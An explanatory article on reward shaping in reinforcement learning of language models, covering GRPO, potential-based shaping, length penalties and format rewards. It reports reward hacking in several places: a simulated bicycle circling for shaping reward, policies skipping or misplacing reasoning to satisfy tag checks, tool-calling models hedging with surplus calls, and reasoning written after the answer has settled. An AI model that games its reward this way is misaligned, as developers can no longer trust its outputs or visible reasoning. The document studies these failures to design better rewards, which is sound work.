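# Reward shaping for format and efficiency in reinforcement learning of language models, and its effects on response length

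## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what reward shaping changes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and each training step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mostly on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer. A reward based only on correct answers does not reward a layout that other software can read, or penalise a response that runs to 30,000 tokens or an agent that queries a search engine forty times. Developers who care about such things add terms to the reward, a practice called reward shaping. The added terms change how long responses are, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Length also drifts when the reward contains no length term, because of how the training formula averages over tokens, where the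 trainer cuts responses off, and which problems it trains on.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a response more likely by raising the probability of each token in it.

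A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training or, for an agent that uses tools, one complete run. Most recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and response length includes both.

The score is usually a verifiable reward, meaning that a rule or a test computes it. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs the tests. A right answer typically scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0 or −1. The program checks only the result, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward.

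### One update, step by step

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network of comparable size to predict how well the policy will do on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and instead compares rollouts with one another.

The trainer takes one prompt and samples a group of rollouts from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long; groups of 8 or 16 are now common. A checker scores every rollout. (In *DeepSeekMath* the scores came from a trained reward model, but the algorithm works the same way with a rule.) The trainer then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

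A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The result, A_i, is the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. If it is positive, the update raises each token's probability in its context, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the formula gives no further incentive to change a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The original formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, which itself affects response length.

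For example, a model might write five answers to one problem, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If only one of the five is correct, the mean reward is −0.6. The correct answer's reward is 1.6 above the mean, and each wrong answer's is 0.4 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.894, gives advantages of +1.79 for the correct answer and −0.45 for each wrong one.

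| Correct answers out of five | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | none in group | no signal |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.894 | +1.79 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.095 | +1.10 | −0.73 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 1.095 | +0.73 | −1.10 |
| 4 | +0.6 | 0.894 | +0.45 | −1.79 |
| 5 | +1.0 | 0 | no signal | none in group |

The rarer outcome gets the larger number. A lone success on a hard problem gets a strong push up, and a lone failure on an easy problem gets an equally strong push down. (These figures divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which is the default in the software library PyTorch. Dividing by n gives +2.00 and −0.50 for the group with one correct answer. The pattern is the same.)

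When all five answers are right, or all five wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from the recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong. Some training recipes discard such groups. Bay and Yearick also proved that, when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of a group's scores determines the strength of the update, which is greatest when the answers split evenly and shrinks to zero as they approach agreement.

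Under this formula, only reward differences within a group affect the advantages. Scoring with 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 gives exactly the same advantages. If all five rollouts earn the same bonus for correct layout, subtracting the mean removes it.

The division also magnifies small differences when there are no large ones. Suppose all five answers are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the developer subtracts 0.00001 per token from the score. The scores run from 0.99 down to 0.95, a small range compared with the reward for a correct answer. After the division, the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, 0, −0.63 and −1.26. A penalty half that size gives the same five numbers. So a group that would otherwise have had no effect on the model now trains it toward shorter answers as strongly as if the scores had differed widely, and the size of the penalty hardly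 matters. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the same thing happens in a group of five wrong answers, and the shortest one becomes more likely.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Reward shaping is much older than language models and was originally meant to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward, so designers also reward it for apparent progress along the way.

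Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half.

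Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example of shaping that changes which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent moves along a row of four positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. The designer adds 3 for each step forward. A step forward then earns +2 and a step back still earns −1, so stepping forward and back earns +1. An agent that repeats this enough times earns more than it would by going to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because stepping forward and back then earns −2, as it did before shaping.

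### Which added terms leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that repair into a theorem. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can stand for any guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any policy that was best under the original reward is then still best under the shaped one, and the reverse holds too. The guess behind Φ can be wildly wrong without breaking the guarantee. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added term is safe in general: unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other form may make a worse policy come out on top.

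The reason is a sum that collapses. For text, s_0 is the prompt, s_1 is the prompt plus one token, and so on. Over a response of three tokens the added terms, each discounted for its position, are

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)) + (γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2))

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and leave γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). For a response of T tokens, the total is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero wherever a response ends, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt then gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

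The condition on end states matters more for text than for the bicycle, because the bicycle task has one goal, while every complete response is a separate end state. If the potential differed between end states, the leftover term would favour some responses over others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits Grześ (2017) with the rule that end states must have zero potential in tasks of finite length.

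Under the theorem, no policy can raise its discounted total by looping, but each step around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore points out that it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that going round a loop earns no shaping reward. The theorem is also about which policy is best, and a neural network after a few hundred updates may be far from the best policy under either the original or the shaped reward.

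Under GRPO with one score per rollout, the guarantee holds trivially. Without discounting, a potential-based term adds the same constant to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the mean removes it, so the term has no effect. It could help only if the trainer assigned credit token by token. So if adding a term to a rollout's total score changes the training, the term was not potential-based.

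### A price per token

Suppose the added term is a fixed penalty c for every token. Without discounting, the potential would have to fall by c at each step, reaching Φ(s_0) − cL after L tokens. It must also be zero at the end, so Φ(s_0) must equal cL. Φ(s_0) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so this cannot hold for both a 1,000-token response and a 4,000-token one. The total penalty, cL, varies with response length, so it can change which policy is best.

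Suppose a policy can approach a problem in two ways. A careful approach is right 90% of the time and uses 4,000 tokens, while a quick one is right 80% of the time and uses 1,000. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts c, the expected scores are 0.9 − 4,000c and 0.8 − 1,000c, which are equal when c is about 0.000033. When c is 0.00001, the careful approach scores higher, with 0.86 against 0.79. When c is 0.00005, the quick approach scores higher, with 0.75 against 0.70, so a policy that maximises its expected score chooses the quick approach and loses ten percentage points of accuracy.

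The break-even penalty depends on the problem. If the quick approach were right only 50% of the time, the careful one would earn more reward until the penalty passed 0.000133. The break-even penalty also depends on the scoring scale. Scoring right and wrong answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the gap between them, which doubles the break-even penalty.

These figures assume a trainer that maximises the average score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which favours the quick approach further. At a success rate of about 85%, some 44% of groups of five contain only correct answers. When such a group includes both approaches, only the length penalty separates their scores, and the division gives the shorter answers as large an advantage under a small penalty as under a large one. A developer who calculates a safe penalty from averages alone will therefore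 set it too high.

The safe form can use length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a network to estimate, at every token, how much of the response remains. They propose using that estimate as the potential, with zero at the end marker. The policy would then get a small credit for each token that brings the end nearer, while the total credit would be the same for long and short responses. They advise freezing the estimator while the policy trains, because the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential. They did not test the proposal in reinforcement learning, so whether it helps is unknown.

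A bonus given at every step can cause the opposite problem by favouring longer runs and delayed stopping, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models wrote for other agents. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone does not accumulate in this way, but it can also change which runs get the highest total reward.

A reward term that fails the theorem's test can still be a reasonable choice. Generating tokens takes time and money, and a developer may sensibly accept 80% accuracy at a quarter of the length. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a direct penalty on length changes the objective, and that it is the right tool when the developer wants to trade quality for lower cost.

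Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as the circling bicycle did. Nobody wanted the bicycle to circle at all, whereas the policy that switches to the quick approach at a penalty of 0.00005 is making the trade-off the developer chose. Cases are harder to classify when the developer never worked out that trade-off and discovers the lost accuracy afterwards. This looks more like a badly set penalty than a hack. Lowering the penalty fixes it, but the bicycle needed a reward that measured something else.

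### Length is not depth

A per-token penalty applies equally to a check that catches an error and a paragraph that restates the answer. To know what is lost when responses get shorter, one has to separate response length, the number of tokens, from deliberation depth, the amount of useful work the reasoning does, such as checking a step, backing out of a dead end, or trying another method. Depth is much harder to measure than length, and researchers have tried several proxies for it.

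The easiest way to look for backtracking and checking in a model's responses is to count the phrases that signal them. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait" and "reconsider" as signs of backtracking, and "verify" or "double-check" as signs of checking. These counts are a weak measure because a model can write "let me double-check" without checking anything. The paper also reports that early in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, average response length on a programming benchmark rose from 765 tokens to 14,600 while accuracy fell from 37.5% to 14.8%.

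*ReasoningFlow* (2026) labelled what each reasoning step does and found that steps the model checked and explicitly corrected went from 64% right to 84% right, so some checking is worth the tokens it uses. But more backtracking does not always mean deeper reasoning, and some of it seems to be a sign that the reasoning is going wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 reasoning traces on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that traces ending in a wrong answer contained more backtracking and more bursts of it late in the trace. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length from another model and found that the wrong ones repeated more calculations and contradicted themselves more often.

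Some researchers look inside the network instead. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from each layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) call a token "deep-thinking" if its prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. They sorted responses into five bins and correlated both token count and the share of deep-thinking tokens with accuracy, for eight model settings on four benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.59 for token count and +0.69 for the share of deep-thinking tokens.

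The gap is large, but correlations computed from five bins are noisy, and the new measure's correlation was −0.66 for one model on one benchmark. The negative correlation for length does not show that cutting tokens would raise accuracy, because hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong answers. The three positive correlations for length all came from one model at its lowest reasoning setting, where more tokens may still have helped.

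Difficulty does not fully explain length either. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that reasoning length tracked maze difficulty only when the maze resembled the training data.

The most direct measure is whether a stretch of reasoning still affects the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the hidden layers of nine models to measure the probability each gave to the correct answer after every step, and compared this with the point at which the written reasoning reached that answer. The two agreed on about 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the probability had already stabilised while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation, and nine in ten of these late steps changed it by less than 0.001. Replacing the text of such steps with other material did not change accuracy.

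This is good evidence that a length penalty can remove a lot of idle text before it removes anything useful. It is weaker evidence that the idle text is worthless, because a check that finds no error also leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and such checks help only on problems where there is an error to find.

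## Format rewards: what they pay for and how models satisfy them

A format reward depends only on how a response is laid out. The usual layout puts the chain of thought between "think" tags and the final answer between "answer" tags.

Tags help a scoring program find the final answer to a mathematics problem among the intermediate numbers in a response. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, a LessWrong post about training a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, compares three ways of finding the answer on 500 responses, 140 of which were correct. Accepting any response that contained the right number let through 57 wrong ones. Reading only the text inside the answer tags let through 2 wrong responses but missed 96 correct ones, mostly because the untrained model often left the tags out. Taking the last number in the response worked best, accepting 5 wrong responses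 and missing 12 correct ones. This method works for arithmetic, but not when the answer is a formula or a list.

Developers also want to separate the reasoning from the answer so that they can read and study it. Sometimes they add a format term because the policy has stopped writing something they wanted. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes a small bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for one task on which the policy had begun to omit its reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model that, when rewarded for accuracy alone, often gave a correct answer straight after its reasoning, with too little explanation for a student. Its developers added a format score that is in effect a length reward for one part of the response, since it is based on the number of characters after the reasoning and the number in the whole response.

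### DeepSeek's two format terms

The best-known format reward comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text. The reward was

R = R_accuracy + R_format

with equal weight on the two terms. The format term rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning inside the think tags. The accuracy check had its own convention, such as a box around the final answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek used rules for both terms because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training.

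DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek tested its language consistency reward on a seven-billion-parameter model. Language consistency held steady during training with the reward but got steadily worse without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly, a loss DeepSeek accepted for readability.

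One possible source of that loss is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies this term just as it magnifies a small length penalty. If every answer in a group is correct, the only remaining difference may be that one chain of thought is 99% English and another 97%, so the policy learns only from word choice on problems it can already solve.

### What a well-formatted wrong answer earns

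Later designs differ mainly in whether layout earns credit of its own and whether a correct answer in the wrong layout still counts.

The simplest way to combine the format and correctness scores is to add them, as DeepSeek did. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) also adds them, but includes penalties. Layout scores +1 or −1, and the answer scores +2 if it is right, −1.5 if it is wrong and −2 if the program cannot read it.

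Other designs are gated, so correctness counts only if the layout is right. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a correct layout earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns 1 more only if the layout is correct. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) sets the whole reward to −2 if the layout is wrong. If the layout is right, a correct answer gets 2, and a wrong one gets −1.5 or −2 depending on how complete it is. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the accuracy score by the format score, so an answer with an accuracy score of zero earns nothing even if its format is correct.

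A third design gives partial credit. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, includes code that gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts this code for training on logic problems, with weights of 0.05 for the tag score, 0.05 for the share of the response that fits the full pattern, and 1 for correctness.

| Design | Right answer, right layout | Wrong answer, right layout | Right answer, no tags | Wrong answer, no tags |
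|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, each term 1 or 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layout +1 or −1, answer 2 or −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 for layout, then 1 for the answer | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 for any layout error | 2 | −1.5 or −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Tag and pattern scores at 0.05 each | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

(Where a right answer without tags earns credit, the table assumes that the scoring program can still find it.)

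With equal weights, a tidy wrong answer earns half the maximum, which looks alarming. But under GRPO, what matters is how each response compares with the rest of its group. Take a group of five: a right answer in the right layout, a right answer without tags, two wrong answers in the right layout, and a wrong answer without tags. The advantages are:

| Rollout | Equal weights | 0.1 for layout, then 1 for the answer | Tag and pattern scores at 0.05 each |
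|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right layout | +1.41 | +1.78 | +1.18 |
| Right answer, no tags | 0 | −0.55 | +1.00 |
| Wrong answer, right layout (two) | 0 | −0.34 | −0.67 |
| Wrong answer, no tags | −1.41 | −0.55 | −0.85 |

Only the last design makes the correct answer without tags more likely. With equal weights, neither that answer nor the correctly formatted wrong answers affect the policy. The gated design makes the untagged correct answer less likely and penalizes it more than the correctly formatted wrong answers.

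When every answer in a group is wrong, a format bonus trains the policy toward correctly formatted wrong answers. If three answers in a group of five have the right format, those three get an advantage of +0.73 and the other two get −1.10, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.1.

The Hugging Face forum post *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise* reports a format score that rose quickly and then stuck at about 0.96. The user's untested theory is that the format reward stops reinforcing the layout once all rollouts have it, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model pulls the policy back toward its earlier behavior until failures reappear. This fits the numbers reasonably well. The user sampled four rollouts per prompt, and if each complies 96% of the time, all four comply in about 85% of groups.

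### How policies got around the rules

A format rule checks for surface features of the text, such as tags, and a policy can produce them without doing what the developer wanted. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The format score was +1 for the right layout and −1 for the wrong one. Under an early version of the rules, the policy skipped the reasoning block and answered directly, or wrote its reasoning inside the answer tags.

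Of these two evasions, skipping the reasoning shortens the response and removes the deliberation. Moving the reasoning into the answer block can leave the length and the deliberation unchanged, but it defeats the purpose of separating reasoning from answer. The researchers then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning block to contain actual reasoning, and the conclusion to be readable and easy to extract. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, which makes the layout much easier for a base model to follow.

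A text pattern can check the number and order of tags but not whether the text between them is genuine reasoning, and widely used code does not check for that. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular training library, describes a function that returns 1.0 if the reasoning is inside think tags and 0.0 otherwise. Hugging Face's test file for that function includes an empty reasoning block among the valid cases.

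The tag counter in the Open-R1 code that Zhao and colleagues adapted does not check order, so a response with all four tags earns full credit even if they are out of order. The pattern score gives full marks to two empty blocks, but it gives zero to a response with a blank line between the blocks, because it allows at most one whitespace character there and a blank line takes two. At a weight of 0.05, these quirks don't matter much when some answers in the group are right, but when all of them are wrong, the policy learns only from these format scores.

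### Strict scoring, soft scoring and no format reward

The best case for strict scoring comes from small models learning to call software tools. A tool call has to be valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and a conversational sentence before it can break the program that reads it. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO. At first they penalized small errors only lightly. The models kept adding explanations around correct calls, filled in arbitrary values when uncertain, and made surplus calls, which still earned some reward.

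The final reward used by Paprunia and colleagues is zero if the output contains any text outside the JSON. Otherwise, valid JSON earns 0.125, the right tool names up to 0.375, and the right arguments up to 0.5. Valid JSON originally earned 0.5, but they reduced this because the models quickly learned to produce it. They report that the models soon learned from the zero score to leave out the extra text.

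Surplus calls get a milder penalty. If the model makes twice as many calls as the task needs, the credit for names and arguments halves. This is enough to remove any advantage from hedging. Suppose one of two tools is right and the model has an even chance of picking it. A single call gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0.125 the other half, an average of 0.5625. Calling both tools gets 0.125 + 0.875/2, which is also 0.5625. If one tool is more likely to be right, calling it alone gets a higher average reward.

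After training, all three models produced valid JSON every time, and the largest gain in overall accuracy was from 6.1% to 71.1%. Paprunia and colleagues give no figures for the soft-penalty runs, so the only evidence that strictness made the difference is their description of what went wrong in those runs.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models, compares a reward for correctness alone with one that gives −1 to any response that breaks a format rule, such as putting the final answer in a box. Many base models cannot follow such rules well at first, so many responses with correct reasoning receive −1. The strict rule limited exploration and lowered final performance. With Llama 3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, response length rose sharply early in training while performance did not improve. The paper recommends making sure that answers can be checked and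 leaving the format fairly free.

The two findings are compatible. Paprunia and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, which produced valid JSON in 73% to 100% of cases. A strict rule sorts rollouts into good and bad if the policy often complies. If it rarely does, most rollouts get the same bad score, and the few that score higher do so because of their layout.

Some developers use no format reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained base models of up to 32 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The models still learned the layout quickly. The 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's own run from the same base model on three benchmarks, using a tenth of the training steps. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the format reward, because Hu and colleagues also used PPO instead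 of GRPO. They concluded that complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking.

This reward still depended on layout because the scoring program read only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them scored 0. The prompt also described the layout and supplied the opening think tag. In effect, this was a gated design with no bonus for wrong answers in the correct format. That seems better than weighting format and correctness equally when the base model can already follow the prompt.

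The LessWrong experiment trained the small model with a reward that accepted the right number anywhere in the response. The share of responses with proper answer tags fell from 39% to 6%, while accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, rose from 26% to 34%. With a reward for format alone, compliance rose from 44% to 100% and accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. A guess inside answer tags gets the full format score, so this reward did nothing to preserve the model's working. A weighted sum of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format raised accuracy to 33% and compliance to 84%. These are single runs on 100 training problems, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the fall in accuracy from 23% to 2.5% is unlikely to be noise.

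### Training on layout and length without correct answers

A much larger experiment got nearly the opposite result. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics problems without telling the trainer whether any answer was right. One version of the reward gave 1 if the response followed the conventions for a mathematical answer, which a symbolic algebra program helped to check, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a term for length. With x as the response's length divided by the maximum, and p = 0.5, the term was

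R_length = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

R_length = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

The score rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response with the wrong layout can earn at most 0 in total.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training with each reward. The percentages in brackets compare each improvement with the improvement from training on correct answers.

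| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Layout only | Layout and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 (87%) | 43.5 (103%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 (91%) | 56.8 (123%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 (77%) | 62.7 (78%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, with extra training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 (59%) | 35.7 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 (101%) | 13.7 (105%) |
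| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 (44%) | 31.8 (88%) |

Xin and colleagues report that the layout-and-length reward reached 92% to 107% of the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. That comparison is generous because it includes the accuracy each model had before training. Measured by improvement alone, the range is 78% to 123%. Rewarding only layout worked well on the Qwen models and on DeepSeek-Math, which started near zero, but gave only about half the improvement on the Llama and Mathstral models.

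The apparent win over correct answers on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model is weak evidence. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems but counts for a third of the three-benchmark average, so two extra AIME problems account for more than half of the 3.8-point lead.

Xin and colleagues tested two objections to the Qwen results. The first was that the models might have seen the benchmark problems before. On three benchmarks considered free of such contamination, rewarding layout alone still raised the average score from 5.2 to 14.6, compared with 16.3 for rewarding correct answers. The second was that even random rewards could raise Qwen scores, as other researchers had found, possibly because GRPO limits changes in token probability. With that limit switched off, the model trained with the layout-and-length reward still scored 55.0.

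A reward that ignores the answer can improve accuracy partly because it makes more answers readable. In a separate test on a benchmark of 500 problems, the seven-billion-parameter model started with 87.3% of its responses in the required format and 61.7% correct. If badly formatted responses never counted as correct, then about 71% of the well-formatted ones were correct. Training on format raised compliance to 96.3%. At the same 71% rate, that increase alone would raise accuracy to 68.1%, and the measured accuracy was 70.1%. Training on correct answers raised compliance to 95.0%, which would predict an accuracy of 67.1%, but the measured accuracy was 74.0%.

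By this rough estimate, readable layout accounts for about three quarters of the gain from layout training and a little under half of the gain from training on correct answers. If the model failed to follow the layout mostly on hard problems, the true shares are smaller.

The rest may come from habits that go along with good layout, such as finishing the solution and then stopping. Xin and colleagues also trained the model to imitate only its own responses that had the right layout. It then got 71.3% correct, about the same as with the layout reward. They argue that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. When they gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly as many as the trained versions. The largest gap was with the model trained on correct answers, which solved three more AIME problems.

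This also suggests why the half-billion-parameter model in the LessWrong experiment had the opposite result. Xin and colleagues warn that their method needs a base model that is already strong at the task. But model strength is only the most likely explanation, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the layout rule and the amount of training data.

About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when layout training and training on correct answers gave almost the same results. After that, layout training brought little further improvement, even after 100 steps. A sharp early rise in benchmark accuracy may therefore be mostly a model learning to present answers it could already find. A developer can check this by tracking layout compliance separately, or by scoring the untrained model with a program that does not require the layout.

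### Response length in the first steps

Xin and colleagues found that responses got shorter over the first 30 steps under all three rewards, which they attribute to the policy dropping redundant text as it learned the layout. This early drop does not require an explicit format reward, since it also occurred in the run that rewarded only correct answers. The layout-and-length reward then made responses longer again, by 14% late in training, while the other two rewards produced no lasting increase.

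Learning a layout does not always shorten responses. When Zhao and colleagues trained an instruction-following model on logic problems, responses first grew quickly, then shrank for a while as the policy adapted to the layout within a limit of 8,192 tokens, and then levelled off. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Llama 3.1-8B wrote much longer responses under the strict format rule, with no benefit. The effect on length seems to depend largely on what the model does before training. If it tends to keep writing after the answer, or to surround a tool call with explanation, learning the layout removes that text and leaves the reasoning unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a format reward throughout training, but its responses still grew steadily for thousands of steps, long after a policy would normally have learned to use a pair of tags.

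## Why responses lengthen or shorten when the reward says nothing about length

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had no length term, so many researchers took the growth of its responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Longer reasoning may have produced more correct answers, so that rewarding correctness made it more common. Alternatively, the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, may have favoured long responses whether or not the extra text helped.

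Before verifiable rewards became common, developers mostly trained chat models against a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. People often prefer longer responses, and the network learns this, so training against it can make responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward from such training, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains in quality. *ODIN* (2024) proposed a reward model with two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained not to, and discarded the first before reinforcement learning began. This cause of growth does not apply when the reward comes from a program that only compares final answers, because such a program has no learned preference for length.

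### When a reward for correct answers leads to thinking

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when rewarding only outcomes can lead an agent to think. They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and don't change the outside world, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. For a language model, these are the tokens that the answer checker doesn't score.

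Their model, the thought Markov decision process, splits the agent's situation into an outside state s, such as the problem and the answer so far, and a thought state τ, such as the reasoning written so far. Let V(s, τ) be the total reward the agent can expect if it carries on with its current policy. If it acts now, it expects V(s, τ). If it first takes a thinking step that leads to the thought state τ', it expects γV(s, τ'), where γ is the discount factor. Improving the policy can replace the action with the thinking step only if

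γV(s, τ') > V(s, τ)

Since γ is at most 1, the current policy must already do better from τ' than from τ, so training on outcomes selects thinking only if the model already gets more answers right after thinking.

In their example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten positions with the goal at the right-hand end. The starting policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the useful thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight there without switching, because every thinking step delays the reward and so discounts it further. Developers usually train language models with a discount factor of γ = 1, so delay doesn't reduce the reward.

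Hanna and Corrado also assume that no reward is negative. Otherwise an agent could go on thinking merely to postpone a penalty.

In a test of whether language models meet the condition, 11 models had to add five four-digit numbers, with and without worked partial sums in the prompt. The partial sums raised every model's accuracy, from 5% to 96% for one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.3% to 28.5% for the weakest model. The test was generous because the prompt included the correct sum of the first four numbers, which left only one addition. It shows that good reasoning helps these models, but not that they would produce such reasoning themselves.

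DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, probably produced some self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 competition problems and found phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in its responses. They found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but that its responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

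### What dividing by length does

GRPO's original formula divides by response length, so each token in a response of L tokens with advantage A gets a weight of A/L. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this creates a length bias.

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.001. The update pushes down the short answer's tokens ten times as hard, so among wrong answers the policy drifts towards long ones. Among correct answers it drifts towards short ones, because their tokens get a stronger push up.

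Part of the bias lengthens responses and part shortens them, so it is not obvious that average length should rise. In effect, the trainer maximises the advantage divided by the response's length (A/L) instead of the advantage alone (A). At the start of a response, the chance of success equals the group's average, so the expected advantage is zero, and dividing it by a greater length changes nothing. The bias matters once a response has started to go well or badly.

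Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and one response has made an error that leaves it a 10% chance of being right. Its expected advantage is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Dividing by length (A/L) gives −0.0016 if the response ends at 500 tokens and −0.0008, half the penalty, if it runs to 1,000 tokens with no better chance. For a response with a 90% chance, the same lengths give +0.0016 and +0.0008, so stopping early is better. The bias therefore mostly lengthens responses that are already likely to be wrong.

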